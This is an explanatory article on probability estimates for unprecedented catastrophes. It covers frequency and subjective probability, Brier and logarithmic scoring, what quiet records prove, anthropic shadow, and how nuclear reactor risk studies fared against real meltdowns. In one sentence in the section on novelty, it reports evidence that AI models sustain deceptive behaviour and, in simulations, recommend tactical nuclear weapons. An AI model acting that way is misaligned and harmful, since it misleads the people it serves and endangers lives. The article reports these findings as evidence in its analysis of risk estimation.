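# Probability Estimates for Unprecedented Catastrophes: Their Track Record and Their Use

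## What a probability means for an event that has never happened

Probability estimates for unprecedented catastrophes cover kinds of disaster that have never happened, or have happened too rarely to give a usable frequency. Nuclear engineers calculate how often they expect a reactor core to melt. Epidemiologists estimate the chance of a pandemic deadlier than any on record, and strategists estimate the chance of a nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. These estimates appear in safety reports, government risk registers and newspaper interviews, usually as a single percentage and often without the reasoning behind it.

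Such estimates raise three practical questions, and the answers all depend on what the probability means. The first is how accurate the estimates have been, since some of them, or forecasts like them, have been tested against events. The second is how to combine estimates into a single number when informed people often give figures that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The third is whether the estimates help anyone decide what to do, since even a reasonable estimate can leave every decision unchanged.

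### Frequencies and degrees of belief

When insurers and doctors give a probability, they mostly mean how often something happens. If 2 of every 1,000 houses in a town burn down each year, a house there has a 0.2% chance of burning down in a year. On the frequency view, a probability is just the number of cases in which something happened divided by the total number of cases in a stated class, which statisticians call the reference class.

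The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the problems that single events pose for the frequency view. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, even if it is fair, and a coin never tossed has no frequency of heads at all. Even when there are many cases, the probability depends on which class is used. A man's chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and he may belong to all three groups. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted the consequence and held that the "probability of death" of a single person has "no meaning at all for us". Extinction by AI resembles the coin that was never tossed, so on a strict frequency view it has no probability, high or low.

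The alternative is to treat probability as a measure of opinion. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure it through betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same idea, and his *La prévision* (1937) gave it its classic form. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it does not. A person's probability for the event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 20p, the probability is 0.2, or 20%.

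The betting definition also explains why opinions should obey the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the statement on it turns out to be true, and someone would pay 30p for a ticket on "a pandemic starts next year" and 80p for one on "no pandemic starts next year". A bookmaker sells this person both tickets for £1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the buyer loses 10p whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is open to a Dutch book if, and only if, their prices break the rules of probability.

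This definition doesn't require past cases, so a one-off event can have a subjective probability without having a frequency. De Finetti went further and denied that there was any other kind of probability. His thesis in the preface to the 1974 edition of *Theory of Probability* was that "probability does not exist", and the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reprints part of that preface with notes. For de Finetti, only the extent of a person's knowledge and ignorance mattered. A forecaster guessing digits in a table is in the same position whether the digits are random or come from a distant stretch of the decimal expansion of π, where they are already fixed and a computer could find them.

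This freedom allows foolish opinions, because a person's opinions only have to be consistent with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody could be almost certain that a particular sentence rules the universe without breaking the rules of probability. Consistency therefore gives no reason to trust a person's probabilities, and the reason has to come from some link between those probabilities and what happens in the world.

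The betting definition also works poorly for extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet. When a solar eclipse crossed Britain in August 1999, one man bet on the end of the world, with a million pounds due to him if he was right. A bookmaker could sell such bets cheaply without believing that doomsday was unlikely, since he would never have to pay out. The usual repair is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone makes the bet. That keeps the number meaningful, but the person no longer has money at stake, which removes much of the pressure to be honest.

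Critics of numerical estimates still invoke a distinction drawn by the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. A champagne producer can treat breakage as a fixed cost because a steady share of bottles burst in the cellar, but a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record and must rely on judgement. Knight thought it misleading to speak of an objective probability that such a judgement is correct. But he was less opposed to numbers than his reputation suggests. He saw every gradation between risk and uncertainty, and held that the difference does not affect how a person acts when facing a single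 isolated decision. He also suggested an approach that forecasting researchers later turned into a method. When events form no group, one can group a single person's judgements on all sorts of matters and see how often that person is right.

### Three kinds of novelty

Knight's gradations matter here because "it has never happened" can describe very different amounts of evidence.

A pandemic that kills 100 million people would be a rare case of a familiar kind of event. Plagues and influenza outbreaks have occurred many times, and historians have rough dates and death tolls for the worst of them. An analyst can use these records to estimate how often large outbreaks occur and extrapolate to sizes not yet seen. The weakness of this method is that past outbreaks may not resemble the next one, since medieval towns had no vaccines or air travel and nobody in 1918 could engineer a virus.

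A designed system that has never failed, such as a new type of reactor, has no accident record to count. But pumps, valves and emergency generators of similar make have run for years in other plants, so engineers know roughly how often they break. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers list the chains of failures that lead to an accident and multiply the probabilities along each chain. If a pump fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it, and its backup fails equally often, both should fail together on 1 occasion in 1,000,000. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which is not true if a flood can reach both pumps. The estimate also omits any chain that no engineer thought of.

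Extinction by AI has no precedent, so its probability can't be calculated from past frequencies or from a list of parts with known failure rates. The available evidence is indirect and consists of arguments about how a disaster could happen, trends in what AI systems can do, tests of present systems, analogies with other technologies, and the judgement of people who have studied these things. Some of the tests do yield frequencies. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, mentions evidence that models keep up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and simulations in which models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of runs. To derive the probability of a catastrophe from either figure, an analyst would have to know how real crises will unfold, how far people will defer to a machine's advice and how society will react to deception, and nobody has counts for any of these.

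An event can belong to more than one of these categories. Nuclear war has features of all of them: two bombs fell on cities in 1945, warning systems consist of parts with failure rates, and a full exchange between nuclear powers would have no precedent. Knight's remark that nothing in experience is absolutely unique also applies, since a loose enough idea of similarity will always produce a reference class. Advanced AI could be classed with new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, or with more capable species meeting less capable ones, where the outcomes have been far worse. The resulting frequency depends mostly on which class is chosen, so it is really a judgement.

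Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to illustrate the difference between randomness and ignorance. A person has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, but the full die could have a star on as few as one face or as many as four. Lohn argues that a single probability conflates these answers, and that for AI, where ignorance outweighs randomness, people should also state how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against. De Finetti would have replied that a person who must now trade a ticket paying £1 for a star needs one price, whatever the source of the doubt. That seems right for the trade, but the price is a poor guide to how firmly anyone should hold the estimate afterwards. A price of 33p based on three faces may need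 to change a lot when the other three are revealed, while the same price based on 10,000 rolls should hardly change. For this reason, some theorists would use a range instead of a single number.

### Grading a forecaster

Weather forecasters were among the first to apply Knight's idea of grouping a person's judgements. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced what is now called the Brier score, a way of grading forecasts, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His example used ten real forecasts, and rain fell on three of the ten occasions. If those ten occasions are the reference class, the base rate of rain, meaning how often it rained in that class, is 30%.

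Suppose three people forecast those same days. Ann says 30% every day. Bob says 60% on five days, including the three wet ones, and 0% on the other five. Carol says 80% on the three wet days and 20% on the seven dry ones.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Ann is perfectly calibrated, because she gave ten days a 30% chance of rain and exactly three were wet. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because they lack discrimination, meaning that she does not give higher probabilities to wet days than to dry ones. Bob is also calibrated, since it rained on three of his five 60% days and on none of the others, and he distinguishes some wet days from dry ones. Carol separates wet days from dry ones completely but is badly calibrated. It rained on all of her 80% days and none of her 20% days, so her probabilities should have been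 more extreme. Even so, she was closer to the truth than Ann every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* give the possibility of a badly calibrated forecaster being closer to the truth than a calibrated one as a reason why some philosophers think calibration alone is a poor measure of a forecaster.

Real forecasters often err in the opposite direction from Carol. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the times forecasters had given rain a probability of 80% or more.

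A scoring rule turns such comparisons into a single grade. In its common form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, written p:

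Logarithmic score = (1/n) × Σ ln(p)

The best possible logarithmic score is 0, and there is no lower limit. If Carol forecasts an 80% chance of rain and it rains, her Brier score for that day is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and her logarithmic score is ln(0.8) = −0.22. If the day stays dry, her scores are 0.64 and ln(0.2) = −1.61.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
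| Ann | 30% every day | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| Bob | 60% on five days, 0% on five | 0.12 | −0.34 |
| Carol | 80% on wet days, 20% on dry | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The real forecasts in Brier's example scored 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2, which equals 0.095 on the table's scale from 0 to 1. The original scale goes up to 2 because Brier's formula adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain". Both scales remain in use. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the 0 to 1 scale, while researchers on forecasting tournaments often use the 0 to 2 scale.

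Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes that the chance of rain is q but announces f expects a score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which simplifies to (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term doesn't depend on f, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals q. Announcing a more extreme or more cautious probability than one believes worsens the expected score, and Brier warned against forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

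The two rules treat extreme forecasts differently. If it had rained on one of Bob's 0% days, his Brier score would have gone from 0.12 to 0.22, and good forecasts later could have made up for it. His logarithmic score would have been minus infinity, however well he forecast afterwards. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends logarithmic scoring for questions about human extinction partly for this reason, and partly because it separates small probabilities better. Suppose that a disaster happens after one person gave it a probability of 1 in 100 and another gave it 1 in 1,000,000. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8. If the disaster does not happen, both people score nearly perfectly under either rule, so years without a disaster do little to show which of them was right.

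Some scholars object that a neutral rule is wrong for catastrophes because underestimating one is much worse than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues reply that a skewed rule would skew forecasts and damage forecasters' credibility. They would rather keep the estimates unbiased and let policymakers weigh the stakes afterwards. Their approach is better because readers who do not know how much a forecaster has inflated an estimate cannot correct for it.

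### Odds and orders of magnitude

Percentages can hide large differences between the probabilities of rare events. A chance of 1 in 100 is 1%, and a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 is 0.0001%. They differ by less than one percentage point and look almost the same on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, but the first is 10,000 times the second. If these are yearly probabilities, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 63% in the first case and about 1 in 10,000 in the second.

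For this reason, people who work with rare events compare their probabilities by ratio. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two figures are four orders of magnitude apart. Lohn cites a group of sceptics who put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried forecasters who put it at 25%. That is a 250-fold difference, or more than two orders of magnitude.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. For rare events, odds and probability are nearly equal. A probability of 1 in 100, for example, is odds of 1 to 99. Odds are useful because you can update them on new evidence by multiplying. If a warning sign is ten times as likely to appear when a disaster is coming as when it is not, a person who sees the sign should multiply the odds of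 disaster by ten. Someone who started at 1 in 100 would then have odds of 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000,000 and reasoned just as correctly from the same sign would end up at about 1 in 100,000.

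## How much can be learned from a record of rare events

Like any other evidence, a record of outcomes changes the odds between rival estimates. Each year multiplies those odds by some factor, whether or not a disaster occurs. When the event is rare, nearly all of these factors are close to 1, so even a long record may provide very little information.

### What a quiet record rules out

Suppose that an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows, so a quiet record counts against large values of p. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

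(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/n. If 600 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the bound on the stroke rate is 1 in 200. Fifty years without a disaster give a bound of 6% a year, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without one. Pooling similar cases shortens the wait. Engineers, for example, add up the operating years of all the world's reactors. This can't be done for extinction, because we have only one world to observe.

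The 6% figure is an upper bound on the yearly probability, not an estimate of it. Fifty years without a catastrophe are consistent with a yearly probability of 1%, and fit a probability of one in a billion even better. Someone with good grounds for an estimate of 0.01% has no reason to raise it to 6% just because the record is short.

### Fifty quiet years and one disaster

Suppose that Dora puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1% and Emil puts it at 0.1%. Fifty years then pass without one. The chance of that was 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, on Dora's estimate and 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%, on Emil's. The likelihood ratio, which is one chance divided by the other, is about 1.6 in Emil's favour. An observer who began with even odds between them would still give Dora a 39% chance of being right.

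If the disaster strikes in the following year, that single event favours Dora by a factor of 10. The whole record, including the fifty quiet years, then favours her by more than 6 to 1.

How many questions would it take to settle the matter? Each quiet one moves the odds towards Emil by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each event moves them towards Dora by 10. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If Emil is right, his average gain per question is

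0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) − 0.001 × ln(10) ≈ 0.0067

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln(20), about 3.0, so reaching it takes about 445 questions on average. If Dora is right, it takes about 213. The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions about ten banks failing in the same year are closer to one question, since one financial crisis could bring down all ten.

The Brier score barely registers the difference between the two forecasters.

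| Record | Dora, Brier | Emil, Brier | Dora, logarithmic | Emil, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 quiet years | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| 50 quiet years, then a disaster | 0.0193 | 0.0196 | −0.100 | −0.136 |

In a tournament that mixes rare events with ordinary ones, gaps this small barely affect the total score. A forecaster who says 70% instead of 60% on one ordinary question, and is right, improves that question's Brier score by 0.07, about 700 times the gap between Dora and Emil in a quiet year. The logarithmic score does better because the gap between two forecasters' total scores equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so each outcome counts according to its strength as evidence.

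Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, points out that if an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400, because zero is closer in absolute terms. Jewson would replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which ranks forecasters as the logarithmic score does. Even that score doesn't penalize a forecast of zero until the event happens, and at 1 in 1,000 per trial, there is a 95% chance that it won't happen in fifty trials.

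No scoring rule can add information that the outcomes lack. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) studied forecasts for small cells of space and time, where the chance of an earthquake might be 0.1%. When a forecast gives every cell the same probability, its score depends on the outcomes only through the number of earthquakes. The paper compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cells, using a test that doesn't assume either is right. More than 12 earthquakes would favour the first forecast, fewer than 2 would favour the second, and 2 to 12 would be inconclusive. Even if 0.1% were exactly true, the test would be inconclusive about four times in five.

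Low estimates are also easier to refute than high ones. If someone puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, a single event in fifty years is strong evidence against the estimate, because it had a chance of only 1 in 20,000 if the estimate was right. A second event would refute it. Dora's 1% is much harder to refute by a lack of disasters. Even if she is right, a whole century will pass without one 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 such years to reject her estimate at the usual 5% level.

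The imbalance is worst when a forecast of extinction covers a single period. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Surviving those five years is only 1.11 times as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest, so survival would be only weak evidence for the lowest estimate over the highest.

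### Calibration below 5%

Ordinary forecasting questions resolve quickly and in large numbers, so the results should show whether forecasters can estimate small probabilities accurately. The best-known data come from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, paid to compete in forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that the project's data include over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers.

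These data are less useful here than their size suggests. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that IARPA chose questions about events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely, such as whether the Assad regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. Forecasts could still fall below 5% as a deadline approached and nothing had happened, but noticing that time is running out is a different skill from judging the probability of a rare disaster. The million forecasts also cover only about 400 questions, so there are only about 400 outcomes to check them against.

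Tetlock and his co-authors, who led or worked on the project, concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect its methods to help less and less as events get rarer. Nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop helping. Tetlock and his co-authors were answering Nassim Taleb and other critics, who had dismissed such tournaments as worthless for extreme risks. They argue that setting priorities among catastrophes involves judging probabilities, whether or not anyone writes the numbers down. That is a good reason to try to improve the judgements, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded. They summarise the opposing case as holding that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such events.

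*Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), published by the forecasting website Metaculus, covers lower probabilities. It found the site's users well calibrated, especially at low probabilities, where the lowest group was 1% to 5%. But only 48 questions had resolved. Even if users had given every question less than 5% and none of the events had happened, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the rate of such events at about 6%. A later set of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI was also too small to show whether the site's forecasts were well calibrated.

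Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have far more cases in this range. But many of the Polymarket contracts priced under 5% are for candidates in races with many contenders, and a single result settles all the contracts on a race.

Suppose, more favourably, that a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent questions. If the forecasts are right, three of the events should happen on average, but by luck there will be one or none about a fifth of the time, and five or more almost as often. We could use a record of that size to identify a forecaster whose 1% forecasts came true 10% of the time, but not to tell whether the right figure was 1% or 0.5%. The published results therefore give some reason to believe that events which good forecasters call unlikely are unlikely, but almost none to believe that these forecasters can tell a 1 in 1,000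 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

### Nobody left to count

Every observer who looks back finds that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this biases estimates based on the historical record. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe is

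PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a giant volcanic eruption that has a probability of P = 0.5 and that humanity would survive with probability Q = 0.1. Only 9% of the histories in which humanity survives contain the eruption, so anyone who takes 9% as the true probability underestimates it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

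They also suggest that the bias may be visible in the dates and sizes of impact craters, since large recent ones are missing. That evidence is weak, and a reader who re-plotted the data in the forum thread *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* found even less sign of the effect. For asteroids, astronomers can also avoid the problem by using telescopes to count the objects now in orbit instead of relying on craters.

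Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the argument leaves out some of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict, but their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose that a supervolcano may erupt once in each of 20 periods, that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that the survivors find traces of two eruptions. The true chance of eruption per period could be 50% or 10%. Given that somebody is alive to count, two eruptions fit the 50% chance better by a factor of about 15, because most histories with many eruptions have no survivors. But the chance of anyone surviving all 20 periods is 6 in a million if the eruption chance is 50%, and 15% if it is 10%, so survival favours the lower figure by a factor of about 23,600. Dividing 23,600 by 15 leaves a factor of about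 1,570 in favour of 10%. Two heads in 20 coin tosses would favour a coin with a 10% chance of heads over a fair one by the same factor, even though coin tosses don't affect whether anyone is alive to count them.

Thomas compares the deadly eruptions to a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once someone has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds nothing to what they know about the coin. Thomas assumes that people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. A critic could restore the bias only with an unusual theory of which observers one might have been, and Thomas's treatment is more natural.

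Humanity's long survival can set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the yearly extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would have given humanity a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so they treat higher rates as all but impossible. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a one-in-ten chance, and they think the true rate is probably lower. The rule of three gives a bound between these two, at about 1 in 67,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000.

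Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested the bound against observation selection, by supposing that humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before anyone could ask the question. If that step happens at random, the bound changes by less than a factor of two, however long the step takes on average. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reached the step would mostly have done so early, so they would observe a short history. The bound fails only if the step takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. They find that implausible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Fossils provide a separate check. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals are also below the bound.

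None of this limits the risk from dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and by the rule of three, that many years without extinction is consistent with a risk of up to nearly 4% a year. For such dangers, analysts need other evidence, including near misses.

### Warnings that work, and forecasts that people remember

A forecast can also change the outcome used to test it. Suppose an engineer gives a dam a 20% chance of bursting this winter, and the owner responds by lowering the water. The dam holds, and the engineer's score suffers even though the warning may have saved a town. Karger and colleagues remark that it would be poor form to celebrate predicting a disaster that people could have averted. The engineer could instead give two probabilities, one with the water lowered and one without, but only one of them could be checked. The problem gets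 worse as forecasters gain influence, because people are most likely to act on warnings they find credible.

Selective memory also distorts the record, because hardly anyone remembers the unlikely events that didn't happen. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal cites this as a warning about multiplying probabilities. Silver later accepted that the figure was far too low, and his most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent. The criticism of his reasoning is fair, but the outcome alone is weak evidence against the forecast, since about one in fifty events correctly given a 2% chance will happen.

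A complete list of forecasts doesn't depend on memory, but the resolved ones can still mislead, because a question about when something will happen resolves sooner if it happens early. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reports that 7 of 41 questions asking for a date had resolved, 6 of them earlier than forecast. Counting only those seven makes it look as if forecasters expected events too late, because it leaves out the questions that were still open. Forecasters had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two of those five had.

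## Calculated accident rates, tested on reactors and the space shuttle

Nuclear reactors and the space shuttle are among the few cases in which a calculated probability of disaster can be tested against a long enough record. The engineers who built the first nuclear power stations tried to calculate how often an accident would happen. Power reactors have since run for more than 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and several cores have melted. NASA's space shuttle flew 135 times, and two of its crews died.

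### How analysts calculate an accident rate

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a way to work out which accidents are possible, how probable each one is and how much harm it would do. Analysts begin by estimating how often each initiating event happens in a year. Initiating events are disturbances such as a broken pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power.

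For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree, which splits into a success branch and a failure branch at every safety system that should respond. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) uses a parachutist as an example. The jump is the initiating event, the main parachute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve opens or fails. Only the path through both failures ends in death. In a reactor, the paths that matter most end in core damage, when the fuel overheats so badly that it could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material.

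Analysts find the chance of failure at each branch with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Bell Labs created fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme, and an early illustration used a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve sticks and the heating fails to switch off because of a fault in the thermostat, the controller or the gas valve. Suppose each of these four parts has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chances of alternative causes roughly add, so there is about a 3% chance that the heating fails to switch off. When failures must coincide, their chances multiply, provided they are independent, so the chance that the tank bursts is 0.03 × 0.01, or about 1 in 3,300.

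The same arithmetic works for a reactor. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, that each of its two emergency generators fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it, and that the staff then fail to restore power in time on 1 in 10 occasions. The rate of core damage along this path is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per year

or 1 in 2 million. Adding up all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. There are a great many paths. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, describe the model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has more than 200 initiating events, including aircraft crashes and a solar storm, 4,260 fault trees, and over 10,000 pages of documentation.

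The inputs to these models have held up fairly well. Siu and colleagues report that when the NRC compared the failure rates of selected components with operating experience, the two were generally consistent. Early analysts had to guess how often some initiating events happen, and their guesses were too high. So if a calculated accident rate is far too low, the analysts most likely missed some paths to an accident or multiplied the probabilities of failures that were not independent.

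### One cause, many failures

If 1 in 20 failures of the emergency generators in the earlier example has a cause that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake, the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. Adding a third generator would make a total failure a hundred times less likely if all failures were independent. If the shared cause stops all three, the third generator only lowers the chance to about 5 in 10,000.

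The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, works out what independence would imply. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 of the 13 would fail together is

13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1 in 85 billion

In March 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of the generators, and three reactor cores melted. No competent analyst would have used Raju's calculation for a plant on that coast. Analysts do allow for shared failures. The Leibstadt model, for example, has 350 groups of components that might fail together. But analysts can include only the shared causes they have thought of, and they need to know how often each one occurs. For very large tsunamis, that frequency matters far more than the reliability of any generator, and the records are much poorer.

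Manufacturers once published figures that did not account for this problem. Around 1970, regulators asked how likely a reactor's emergency shutdown system was to fail when needed. General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American reactors, called the company's estimate "nonsense". According to Wellock, experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a reactor in West Germany.

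### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had its own history of failed calculations. In 1957 it published a study of the worst accident its scientists could imagine, which they estimated would kill 3,400 people. The study reported only that experts thought the probability "exceedingly low", and some of those experts had refused to give a number. For an update in 1965, a contractor tried two methods. The short operating record showed only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A mixture of judgement and failure data gave estimates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish them.

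In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again with fault trees and event trees. Nearly 60 people worked on what became the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects, which was what they expected to hear. The 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. The 1975 final report put it at about 1 in 20,000 (quoted in Rose and Sweeting, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, 2018). It also predicted that most core melts would do much less harm than people feared.

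The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from hurricanes, air crashes and meteorites. Critics objected that the air crash figures came from counting actual crashes, whereas the reactor figures came from a new and untested calculation. The report noted that reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but this record gave the calculation almost no support. By the rule of three, it shows only that the yearly chance of a melt in any one reactor was below about 1 in 67.

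After a congressional hearing in 1977, the NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. As Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, the Lewis Committee praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But the committee found that the study had understated its uncertainties, had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and had covered only reactors running at full power. Rasmussen's team had also analysed just two plants. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimates as reliable.

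Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, while an indicator in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted.

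The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to this kind of accident. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause contributed more to the risk. The team also expected the containment building to hold in an accident this severe, and it did. The study didn't include the exact sequence, in which operators misunderstood their instruments and turned off working pumps, and the reactor was a different make from the two it had analysed. Its ranking of dangers was still useful, even though nobody could then confirm its estimate of the total risk.

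Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis Committee, later said that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". This assessment is too generous, given what the committee found about fires and earthquakes. In March 1975, months before the final report appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The report included only a cursory analysis of the fire, and analysts developed proper fire models later.

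Others defended the total as well. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, argued from the operating record of the time that the core-melt figure could be too low by at most a factor of four.

### Counting melted cores

Raju tested the calculations against the world's record up to the end of 2012. By then commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and he counted eight accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima. That is one accident in about 1,900 reactor-years. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about 0.8 accidents.

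GRS, a German organisation for reactor safety, counts 415 reactors in operation worldwide. If about that many ran in each of the 13 years after 2012, the total had reached about 20,600 reactor-years by the end of 2025. There were no further core melts at power reactors in those years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is now 1.0. Raju's eight accidents now amount to a rate of 1 in 2,600 reactor-years.

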